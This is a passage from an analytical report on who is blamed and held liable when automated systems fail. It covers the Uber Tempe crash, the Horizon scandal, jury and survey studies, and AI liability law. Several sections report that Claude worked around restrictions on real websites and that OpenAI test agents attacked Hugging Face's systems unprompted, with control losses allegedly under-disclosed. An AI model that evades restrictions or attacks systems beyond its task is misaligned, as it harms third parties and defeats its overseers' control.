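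The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The road was lit and nothing blocked the view. Vasquez's brakes worked, she had been trained to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber banned phones at the wheel. She therefore had more control than Elish's definition suggests.

Her employer had nevertheless given her a job that people do badly. The NTSB says research consistently shows that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse as the failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times in all.

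When Vasquez joined Uber, each test car carried two people. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It had installed a tablet that made recording simpler, and using one person per car let it run more cars. The driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and had nobody beside her to notice if she stopped watching.

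Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Managers therefore knew about the problem, but we can't tell from these figures how common it was, because Uber kept no record of how many checks it had made. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez, who had received a bonus for her performance a few months earlier.

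Uber's safety arrangements were weak in other ways. Its self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management, so the same person ran the tests and judged their risks. Uber applied its drug-testing policy only sporadically.

Uber used motorised dummies to train its drivers to expect pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. The company therefore knew about the hazard, but it had built software that did not account for it, disabled the Volvo system that might have handled it, and left one person to deal with it.

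### How investigators and prosecutors divided the blame

The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. Most of the report's findings and recommendations concern organisations. Its statement of probable cause still begins with Vasquez, so someone who reads only the first line learns only that she failed to watch the road because her phone distracted her. The statement then lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributes all three to an inadequate safety culture. The last factors it lists are Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

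Board member Bruce Landsberg argued in a separate statement that Uber's management had been complacent too. He said Uber removed the second person because everything had been going so well, which is the same mistake drivers make when they stop watching.

Elish recounts that within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Television channels repeatedly showed film of Vasquez looking down and then gasping, but there was no comparable film of Uber's managers deciding to put one person in each car.

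The Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) decided whether to bring charges because the local prosecutors in Maricopa County had previously worked with Uber. In a letter, the office found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, as quoted by Wamsley in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. It also recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further, according to Shepardson and Somerville (2019) in *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*.

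Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, more than five years after the crash. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, as *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* notes, and no court convicted the company or any of its managers.

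*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. Porter and colleagues use almost the same case, instant takeover of an autonomous vehicle, as an example of a task nobody should be given because it isn't achievable. That argument is weaker in Vasquez's case, because the task she neglected began long before the alert, and she could have looked up more often. It would be decisive if she had been watching the road and had reacted to the alert.

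Porter and colleagues also distinguish the injustice of overloading some actors with responsibility from that of letting others evade it. In Tempe, the evidence for evasion is much stronger than for overloading. Streaming a show at the wheel would probably count as a reckless violation under Reason's culpability test, since the rule against phones was easy to follow, and probation does not seem a harsh sentence for it. But the operator's guilt does not excuse the managers who removed her colleague, left the recordings unwatched and switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

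Uber's changes after the crash show how much it could have done beforehand. It stopped testing for nine months, then put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away, kept Volvo's braking system on, and changed the software to store an object's earlier positions. In Uber's simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and prevented the crash. The company also set up an independent safety department, and the NTSB recommended that it finish building a safety management system with all four usual components.

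### The Horizon scandal

Vasquez's own conduct makes Tempe a mixed example. The British Post Office scandal is a clearer example, although the software was an ordinary accounting system with no AI.

The Post Office began installing Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of the branches, used it to record sales and balance their accounts. Software faults sometimes made it look as if money was missing. The Post Office treated these shortfalls as debts the subpostmasters owed under their contracts, and often as evidence of theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, most of them prosecuted by the Post Office itself.

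The subpostmasters had formal control because they signed the accounts, but they had little real control. They could not examine the underlying data well enough to find out why a figure was wrong, whereas Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, watched a shortfall of about £2,000 double while she followed the helpline's instructions. Many subpostmasters also recalled being told that nobody else was having trouble, which made each of them look like the exception.

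The Post Office had a clear reason to blame subpostmasters rather than Horizon. As long as the system was considered reliable, the Post Office could treat the missing money as real and demand it. Accepting that Horizon was unreliable would have put every earlier conviction in doubt. English courts made it easier to blame subpostmasters by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

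A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could produce errors, but that the Post Office "maintained the fiction" that its data was always accurate. He also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. In 2024, Parliament had taken the unusual step of overturning hundreds of convictions by statute.

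Vasquez could have prevented the harm by doing her job, but most subpostmasters could not, because Horizon could show a false shortfall even when they entered every sale correctly. The Horizon case also casts doubt on the idea that crumple zones depend on sudden, dramatic accidents. The Post Office blamed its branches one at a time for about fifteen years, mostly without publicity, which was easier because each case was isolated.

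### What aviation professionals answered

Berlenga found that few people in aviation blamed the planner for a failure of the Digital Executive, contrary to what these cases might suggest. The 231 respondents to the EASA survey each chose one party as responsible and one as accountable for the loss of separation.

| | Should be held responsible | Should be held accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Air navigation service provider (the control centre's operator) | 79 (34.2%) | 90 (39.0%) |
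| Designer of the Digital Executive | 53 (22.9%) | 30 (13.0%) |
| Approval or oversight authority | 36 (15.6%) | 63 (27.3%) |
| Manufacturer of the Digital Executive | 34 (14.7%) | 35 (15.2%) |
| Human Planner | 29 (12.6%) | 13 (5.6%) |

Respondents chose the service provider most often for both responsibility and accountability, which agrees with the principle that accountability stays with the organisation. But it led on responsibility only because the survey listed the designer and manufacturer separately. Together, those two received 87 choices (37.7%), more than the service provider did. Their combined share fell to 28.1% for accountability. The regulator gained the most from responsibility to accountability, perhaps because respondents associated responsibility with making or running the software and accountability with having allowed it into service.

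The survey's list of who could be held accountable did not include the AI. Respondents could also suggest their own answers, and one wrote in the Digital Executive. Several others wanted every party except the planner to share accountability, and another proposed the politicians who had thought the system was a good idea.

The figures should be treated with caution. EASA circulated the survey to its AI community and through digital channels, so the respondents selected themselves. More than three-quarters had over ten years' experience in aviation, and about 17% worked for national authorities. The wording of the question may matter even more, because it attributed the loss of separation to a failure of the Digital Executive and asked respondents to imagine that they were the Human Planner. People are unlikely to blame themselves for a failure they have been told was the machine's.

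Respondents were much less divided on whether accountability for highly automated and AI-based systems should be regulated, with 227 of the 231 (98.3%) saying it should. They may have wanted regulation because they doubted that their own view of the planner would prevail after a real accident. One feared that "any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine".

### Experiments on blame

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested how the public divides blame between people and machines. Participants judged invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car, one driving and the other able to step in. The researchers varied whether each driver was a human or a machine, and which of them made a mistake.

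When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have, so more of the blame fell on the human. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might put too little pressure on carmakers to fix faulty software, and that lawmakers might need to set the standards instead.

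This result fits both Tempe and the EASA survey. In Tempe, the software and the driver both failed, and the public focused on the driver. In the survey's air traffic scenario, only the software failed, and few respondents chose the human. If an investigator finds any mistake by the planner, the public will therefore see the case differently, even if the mistake was small and the software's was large.

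A machine that only gives advice can also attract some blame. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) described drivers helped by a warning system and asked people to rate how responsible the driver and the system were for the outcome. Participants assigned some responsibility to a system that used AI but hardly any to a purely mechanical one, although they regarded both as mere tools. They also gave the AI more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when an accident happened, which is unfavourable for the human user.

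In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), more than 1,300 US adults acted as mock jurors in a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Each version of a case used the same scan and changed only the part played by AI. The table gives the share of jurors who sided with the patient.

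| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found the problem, and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Radiologists who disagreed with an AI that turned out to be right fared about 17 percentage points worse in the first case and 13 in the second. Agreeing with an AI that turned out to be wrong gave no reliable protection, because the small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. This is half of the double bind Kirwan predicted, and it gives radiologists a reason to follow the AI even when they doubt it.

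The jurors' reaction had some basis, since an alert that a radiologist dismisses is evidence that the problem was visible. But that evidence is weaker if the AI often raises false alarms. Participants who learned the AI's error rates tended to be more lenient, especially in the brain bleed case. A control centre that keeps good records of the AI's wrong advice could therefore help its planners in court as well as in training.

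None of these studies covered the managers who put a system into service, so they leave open whether people blame a manager less when a machine is involved. They also all used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear evidence for days and discuss it with one another.

### Why professionals and the public may differ

Professionals may understand accidents better than the public does. Someone who has worked in a control centre knows who decides the staffing and who approves the software, and can picture a planner who has no way to step in. Most people don't see those decisions, but they can easily imagine the person at the screen.

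But the studies differ in too many other ways to establish this. Berlenga's respondents chose from a list of five parties, only one of which was frontline staff, whereas participants in the driving experiments judged a driver and a machine. Nobody was hurt in the air traffic scenario, but a pedestrian died in the scenarios used by Awad and colleagues. The professionals also imagined themselves in the planner's place, and most drivers would probably judge Vasquez less harshly if they imagined being her.

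A fair comparison would give both groups the same scenario and the same answer options, and would vary whether the planner had also made a mistake. If the professionals lost sympathy for a planner who had overlooked something, their answers to the EASA survey would give planners little reassurance, because an investigator can nearly always find something that somebody overlooked.

### When there is no operator to blame

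The cases so far involve a person close enough to the machine to take the blame. As AI agents do more work unsupervised, some failures will have no such person. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described examples in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). During tests and internal use, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

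Anthropic published the findings itself and called the impact minimal. It also changed the conditions the models worked under by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The response resembles what the system approach recommends, but it is a poor test of whether a company will resist blaming its staff. Anthropic was both developer and deployer, and there was no safety driver whose conduct could distract attention from its own.

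Critics focused on the delay. In one case from July, the company took about two months to detect and report what had happened, and the police department affected called the delay "unacceptable", *Fortune* reported. The complaint is fair even if the harm was small, because the people affected could not correct a problem that they did not know had come from an AI system. Uber's unwatched cameras had a similar weakness. The control centre's list of accountable people should therefore include someone responsible for reading the Digital Executive's logs within a set number of days.

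## How law holds organisations to account

A list of accountable people binds only the organisation that wrote it. If the Digital Executive's failure killed passengers, their families would need a court to order compensation, and the defendants might try to blame the software.

Air Canada came close to doing so in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claim that a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada stated on another page of the website that it did not reduce fares after travel, and it refused to refund the difference.

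Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care and gave him untrue or misleading information, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument a "remarkable submission" (quoted in Sookman, 2024). It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

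According to Mondaq, the tribunal also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers could not be expected to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars.

The tribunal read Air Canada's argument as a claim that its chatbot was a legal person, though the airline never said so outright. The argument would have failed even without that reading, because companies are normally responsible for what their agents tell customers. The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada apparently offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had built it. An airline that could show months of careful testing would have a better defence, so the decision does not settle how much care is enough.

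### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has made the rule explicit for civil lawsuits. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the state Assembly voted 78 to 0 to give final approval to the bill that created this section. Labour unions had supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry group TechNet opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

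Defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, says they can also still present evidence that other people or companies were at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The table applies the ban to an invented lawsuit in California over a collision that the Digital Executive failed to prevent.

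| Defendant's argument | Does the law allow it? |
|---|---|
| The software made the decision by itself, so we are not liable | No |
| The aircraft would have collided anyway, because one had a faulty altimeter | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have foreseen a failure of this kind | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The control centre had switched off our backup alert | Yes, as evidence of another party's fault |

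American courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. A developer that knows its software's miss rate can therefore foresee a collision. The ban would help victims less if an AI system did something of a kind that nobody had seen before, because the defendant could then argue that the harm was unforeseeable, even though this may look like the forbidden argument in different words.

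The word "used" could also cover a pilot or a radiologist. If so, an operator sued by a patient or passenger could not blame the AI either, though they could still point to mistakes by the employer or the developer. A law meant to stop companies from blaming machines could add to the pressure on people in a moral crumple zone.

At least one plaintiff has already relied on section 1714.46. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in September under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. LASST cited section 1714.46 to rule out the defence that the agents acted on their own. It argued that "OpenAI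 is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

The ban may not help LASST much. It applies where AI allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST. The nonprofit describes its injury as dozens of hours of staff time spent briefing regulators and others about the incident. The computer crime law also requires the defendant to have acted knowingly, so even if OpenAI cannot say that its agents acted autonomously, LASST still has to show that the company knew what the agents were doing.

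A liability rule is enforced only if someone with the right to sue decides to do so. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not taking action.

### Answering for employees and for products

The law already holds organisations responsible for many things that their leaders did not do or order. Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job, even if the employer took all reasonable care. If the Human Planner carelessly accepts an aircraft into a crowded sector and it collides with another, the victims can claim compensation from the centre without proving that any manager made a mistake.

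This rule depends on an employee having committed a wrong. Software is not an employee, and courts do not treat it as capable of negligence. When the centre replaces a controller with the Digital Executive, the victims of a collision lose a route to compensation. They can no longer win by proving that the controller was careless, and must prove instead that the centre was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the software, or that the software was defective. Some legal scholars would close this gap by making employers liable for an AI system as if it were an employee. The tribunal in *Moffatt* avoided the problem by treating the chatbot's words as the airline's own, which is easier to do with information on a website than with a turn that software ordered.

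Product liability applies to the developer. A manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product, and in many legal systems the victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or the lack of an adequate warning. A Digital Executive that cannot recognise an emergency descent might have a design defect. If the developer knew this and did not tell the centre, the missing warning might be a second defect. American courts have disagreed about whether software sold by itself counts as a product, but they readily treat it as one when it is built into a car.

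Air passengers have a more direct claim. Under the Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty on international flights, an airline must pay compensation for a passenger's death or injury in an accident, up to 151,880 special drawing rights (roughly $200,000) per passenger, whether or not it was at fault. Above that amount, it avoids liability only if it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. Families could therefore recover the first part of their loss from the airline without having to understand the Digital Executive, and the airline could then claim against the centre or the developer. Of the rules discussed here, this one is closest to ICAO's idea of accountability, because the organisation answers for the outcome without anyone having to prove fault.

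### Dividing fault without giving software a share

When several parties contribute to an injury, many courts assign each a percentage of the fault. They can assign fault only to people and organisations, and they treat an AI system's behaviour as evidence about the company that designed it and the person who used it.

*Benavides v. Tesla* is an example of this. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Electrek reports that the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

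The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Tesla argued that the crash was entirely the fault of the driver, McGee. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Hoodline (2026) puts the compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses, at $129 million.

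| | Share of fault | Share of compensatory damages |
|---|---|---|
| McGee | 67% | $86.43 million |
| Tesla | 33% | $42.57 million |
| Total | 100% | $129 million |

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, so Tesla owed $242.57 million in all. The jury assigned no share of the fault to Autopilot itself. If it could have moved 20 of Tesla's 33 percentage points to the software, Tesla would have owed 13% of the compensatory damages, or $16.77 million, and the victims would have been left with a $25.8 million claim against software that has no money to pay it.

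Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share. Some other places apply joint and several liability, which lets victims collect all of their compensation from any one defendant, who must then try to recover the other defendants' shares from them. A court applying that rule could have ordered Tesla to pay the whole $129 million. The choice of rule determines whether the victims or the other defendants bear the loss when one defendant cannot pay. Few drivers could pay McGee's $86 million share, although the exact shortfall in this case is unclear because he had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial.

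Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla has appealed to the regional federal appeals court. According to Particle.news' *Judge Upholds $243 Million Verdict Finding Tesla Partly Liable*, Tesla also argues that a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its share of the compensatory damages, but the plaintiffs dispute this. If that limit applies, the punitive damages would fall to $127.71 million and the total to $170.28 million.

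In July 2026 two groups filed arguments in support of Tesla. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) contends that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and stresses that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The second point is weak because the percentages compare the parties with each other, so a company can behave very badly and still receive the smaller share if the driver behaved worse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to making carmakers liable for leaving out safety features that are not standard in the industry. This concern is more serious, since a jury that has just heard about a death may think any missing feature was essential. But if following industry practice always protected a manufacturer, a whole industry could avoid liability by leaving out the same safeguard.

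The verdict partly fits the experiments in which people blamed a machine less when its human driver had also made a mistake. The jury put most of the fault on McGee but still held Tesla liable. In the criminal case over the Uber crash in Tempe, only the safety driver was convicted, whereas a civil jury can find both the driver and the company at fault.

Bloom had also penalised Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, Electrek reports. The company had denied having certain data from the crash, but an outside researcher retrieved it. Without that researcher, the jury might have decided the case on much less evidence. To assign fault accurately, courts depend on companies to produce the records they hold.

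### The European Union's rules

The European Union has tried to regulate AI before it causes harm and to make compensation easier to obtain afterwards. By early December 2026, it had postponed some of the preventive rules and abandoned part of the compensation rules.

| Measure | What it requires | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: high-risk systems | Human oversight, and duties for the organisations that use the systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
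| AI Act: AI literacy | Measures to make staff competent to use AI | Applied from February 2025, then weakened |
| New Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products, including software | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| AI Liability Directive | Would have made it easier to prove fault | Withdrawn in 2025 |

The 2024 AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and suspend its use if they think it presents a serious risk. For a large company, the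 maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties come close to the test of authority, information and time that the control centre applied to its own assignments, but they do not cover time unless "support" includes it. A hospital could give a well-trained doctor full authority to reject the AI's advice and still allow only ten seconds for each patient.

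Amendments in the Digital Omnibus package postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They also weakened the original requirement that developers and deployers do their best to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Commission had proposed that governments should merely encourage it.

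The Act leaves most rules on aviation AI to the EU's aviation legislation, and requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules about AI used as a safety component. Those requirements include designing systems so that people can oversee them, but not the Act's separate duties for deployers. Whether a control centre must give its planners enough authority and support will therefore depend mainly on the rules that EASA helps to write.

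**The Product Liability Directive.** The new directive makes clear that software is a product, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A person who suffers injury, damage to private property or loss of private data has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the developer was careless. The developer remains liable for defects that appear after the sale if they come from updates or anything else it controls, and it cannot exclude its liability to the victim by contract.

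The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can then try to disprove it. In the Horizon cases, by contrast, the English courts presumed that the computer system was working correctly.

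Unless national law excludes this defence, developers can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer might try this when a neural network fails in a way nobody has seen before. Showing that its own engineers were surprised would not be enough, because the standard is the most advanced knowledge available at the time.

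The Product Liability Directive applies to manufacturers and, in some cases, importers and sellers. It does not cover organisations that merely use software, unless they modify it substantially. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022, partly to help people claim compensation from careless users of AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

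Deployers are therefore liable mainly under national law, which often requires the victim to prove fault. European law will make it easiest to get compensation from the company that built the AI. This is nearly the reverse of the aviation principle described by Ziakkas and colleagues, who place accountability with the organisation that uses the AI.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents involved, so the suit is the clearest current test of whether a company is legally responsible for harmful acts that nobody ordered its AI to carry out.

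The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack by OpenAI's agents was "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. It does not allege that OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. Attorney General Bonta said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," at a press conference quoted by Wells (2026) in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*.

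OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general's office. In its complaint, however, the state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state also alleges that the company acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

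LASST has to persuade a court that OpenAI knowingly entered another company's computers. The state's approach avoids some of that difficulty because Bonta can concentrate on what OpenAI's own staff did, such as choosing how to test the models and describing the safeguards to the public. A company that stores explosives carelessly can be liable for a blast even though it never ordered one. OpenAI might reply that the agents' behaviour was too unusual to foresee, but that would be harder to argue if, as Pusateri says, every major laboratory had identified the challenge.

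One legal claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community or a considerable number of people share. For that claim, the state must show a danger to the public, not just an injury to Hugging Face. Hugging Face said that the agents reached five customer datasets, while OpenAI said that its own customers' data and services were unaffected. A judge could find that OpenAI made serious mistakes and still doubt that its testing is a public nuisance.

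The fines alone would be small for OpenAI. The state is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted one violation for each of about 700 agents, the total would be $3.5 million. The other remedies matter more. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates.

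*Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) contrasts the suit with California's treatment of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. After a series of traffic violations in November, the state's vehicle regulator ordered Waymo's cars off freeways with immediate effect. A regulator that controls a permit can stop a dangerous activity before a court decides who was at fault. Bonta has to persuade a judge first, which could take years.

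### Denying machines legal personhood

Some American states have ruled out treating an AI system as a defendant. Idaho passed a law in 2022 denying personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that also denies personhood to plants, bodies of water and the weather. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient, barring them from marrying or managing a company, and making their owners or users responsible for the harm they cause.

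These laws prevent a company from making an AI system liable for the company's mistakes, which is the danger that opponents of legal standing for AI describe. But no state treats AI as a person, so for now the laws change little in practice. Most of them also do not specify who must pay. A victim in Idaho cannot hold the software liable and still has to prove a case against somebody else. The Ohio bill names owners and users, though it could place too much liability on a user who had no say in the design.

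Governments made similar commitments in 2019, when the countries taking part in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons adopted eleven guiding principles. One is that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another calls for a responsible chain of human command and control, which resembles ICAO's lines of accountability. The principles are not binding and apply only to weapons.

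UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, took a broader position in its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which 193 countries adopted in 2021. It says that an AI system can never replace "ultimate human responsibility and accountability". A later passage says that both must lie with "natural or legal persons", meaning people and organisations such as companies, and that AI systems should not be given legal personality. This principle is very close to the one in aviation, but the Recommendation does not provide for an accountable executive or penalise countries that ignore it. It shows that governments agree with the principle, but a victim seeking redress still needs a national law and a defendant.

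### Where the law falls short

**Proof of fault.** Accountability in ICAO's sense does not depend on fault, but a victim's claim often does. Suppose the Digital Executive misses a conflict after the centre tested it thoroughly and trained its staff well. The accountable executive must still explain the failure and put it right. But a court applying ordinary negligence law may find that the centre owes the victims nothing. A product claim against the developer would also fail if the software was as safe as people were entitled to expect, which is possible even if it makes a rare mistake.

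Fault is easier to prove when there is a record of managers' decisions. In July 2002, two aircraft under the control of the Swiss company Skyguide collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. One controller was working alone because the company tolerated a practice of letting the other rest at night, and some equipment was out of service for maintenance. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers of negligent homicide and acquitted four other employees. The case shows that courts can hold managers responsible for an accident even when someone else was operating the system. With AI, the equivalent decision may be an engineer's change to a setting during a software update. Without a record of who approved it, a prosecutor would have much less evidence.

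Many software contracts cap the supplier's liability to its customer, often at one year's fees. Suppose that a collision costs the victims €10 million, and a court would assign 60% of the fault to the software's developer and 40% to the centre that used it. The victims collect the full amount from the centre, which would normally recover €6 million from the developer. If their contract caps the developer's liability at €2 million, the centre bears €8 million of the loss even though it was less at fault. The developer pays €4 million less than it otherwise would and has less reason to fix its software.

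Such a clause doesn't bind the victims, who never signed it, and under the new EU directive they can also sue the developer for a defective product. But the directive generally lets companies divide the cost among themselves. A national air traffic provider may have enough bargaining power to refuse the clause, while a small medical practice usually has to accept the supplier's terms or do without the software. Some contracts also require the customer to reimburse the supplier for third-party claims.

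**Companies that cannot pay.** Victims who win a judgment can collect only what the defendant and its insurers are able to pay. A new company with little money can put dangerous software on the market and close when the claims arrive. Its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. Under joint liability, victims can still recover from another defendant if it is solvent, but that defendant then bears the insolvent company's share. The new EU directive allows but does not require governments to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies.

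EU aviation law deals with part of this problem in advance by requiring airlines to carry insurance for injuries to passengers and people on the ground. No general EU rule requires the same of AI developers. Lawmakers could extend the requirement to developers of systems that can kill people, though insurers would struggle to price risks with no history of claims. Until lawmakers do so, the centre can ask for proof of the developer's insurance before it signs a contract. If the developer cannot get insurance, the centre can treat that as a reason to look more closely at the software.
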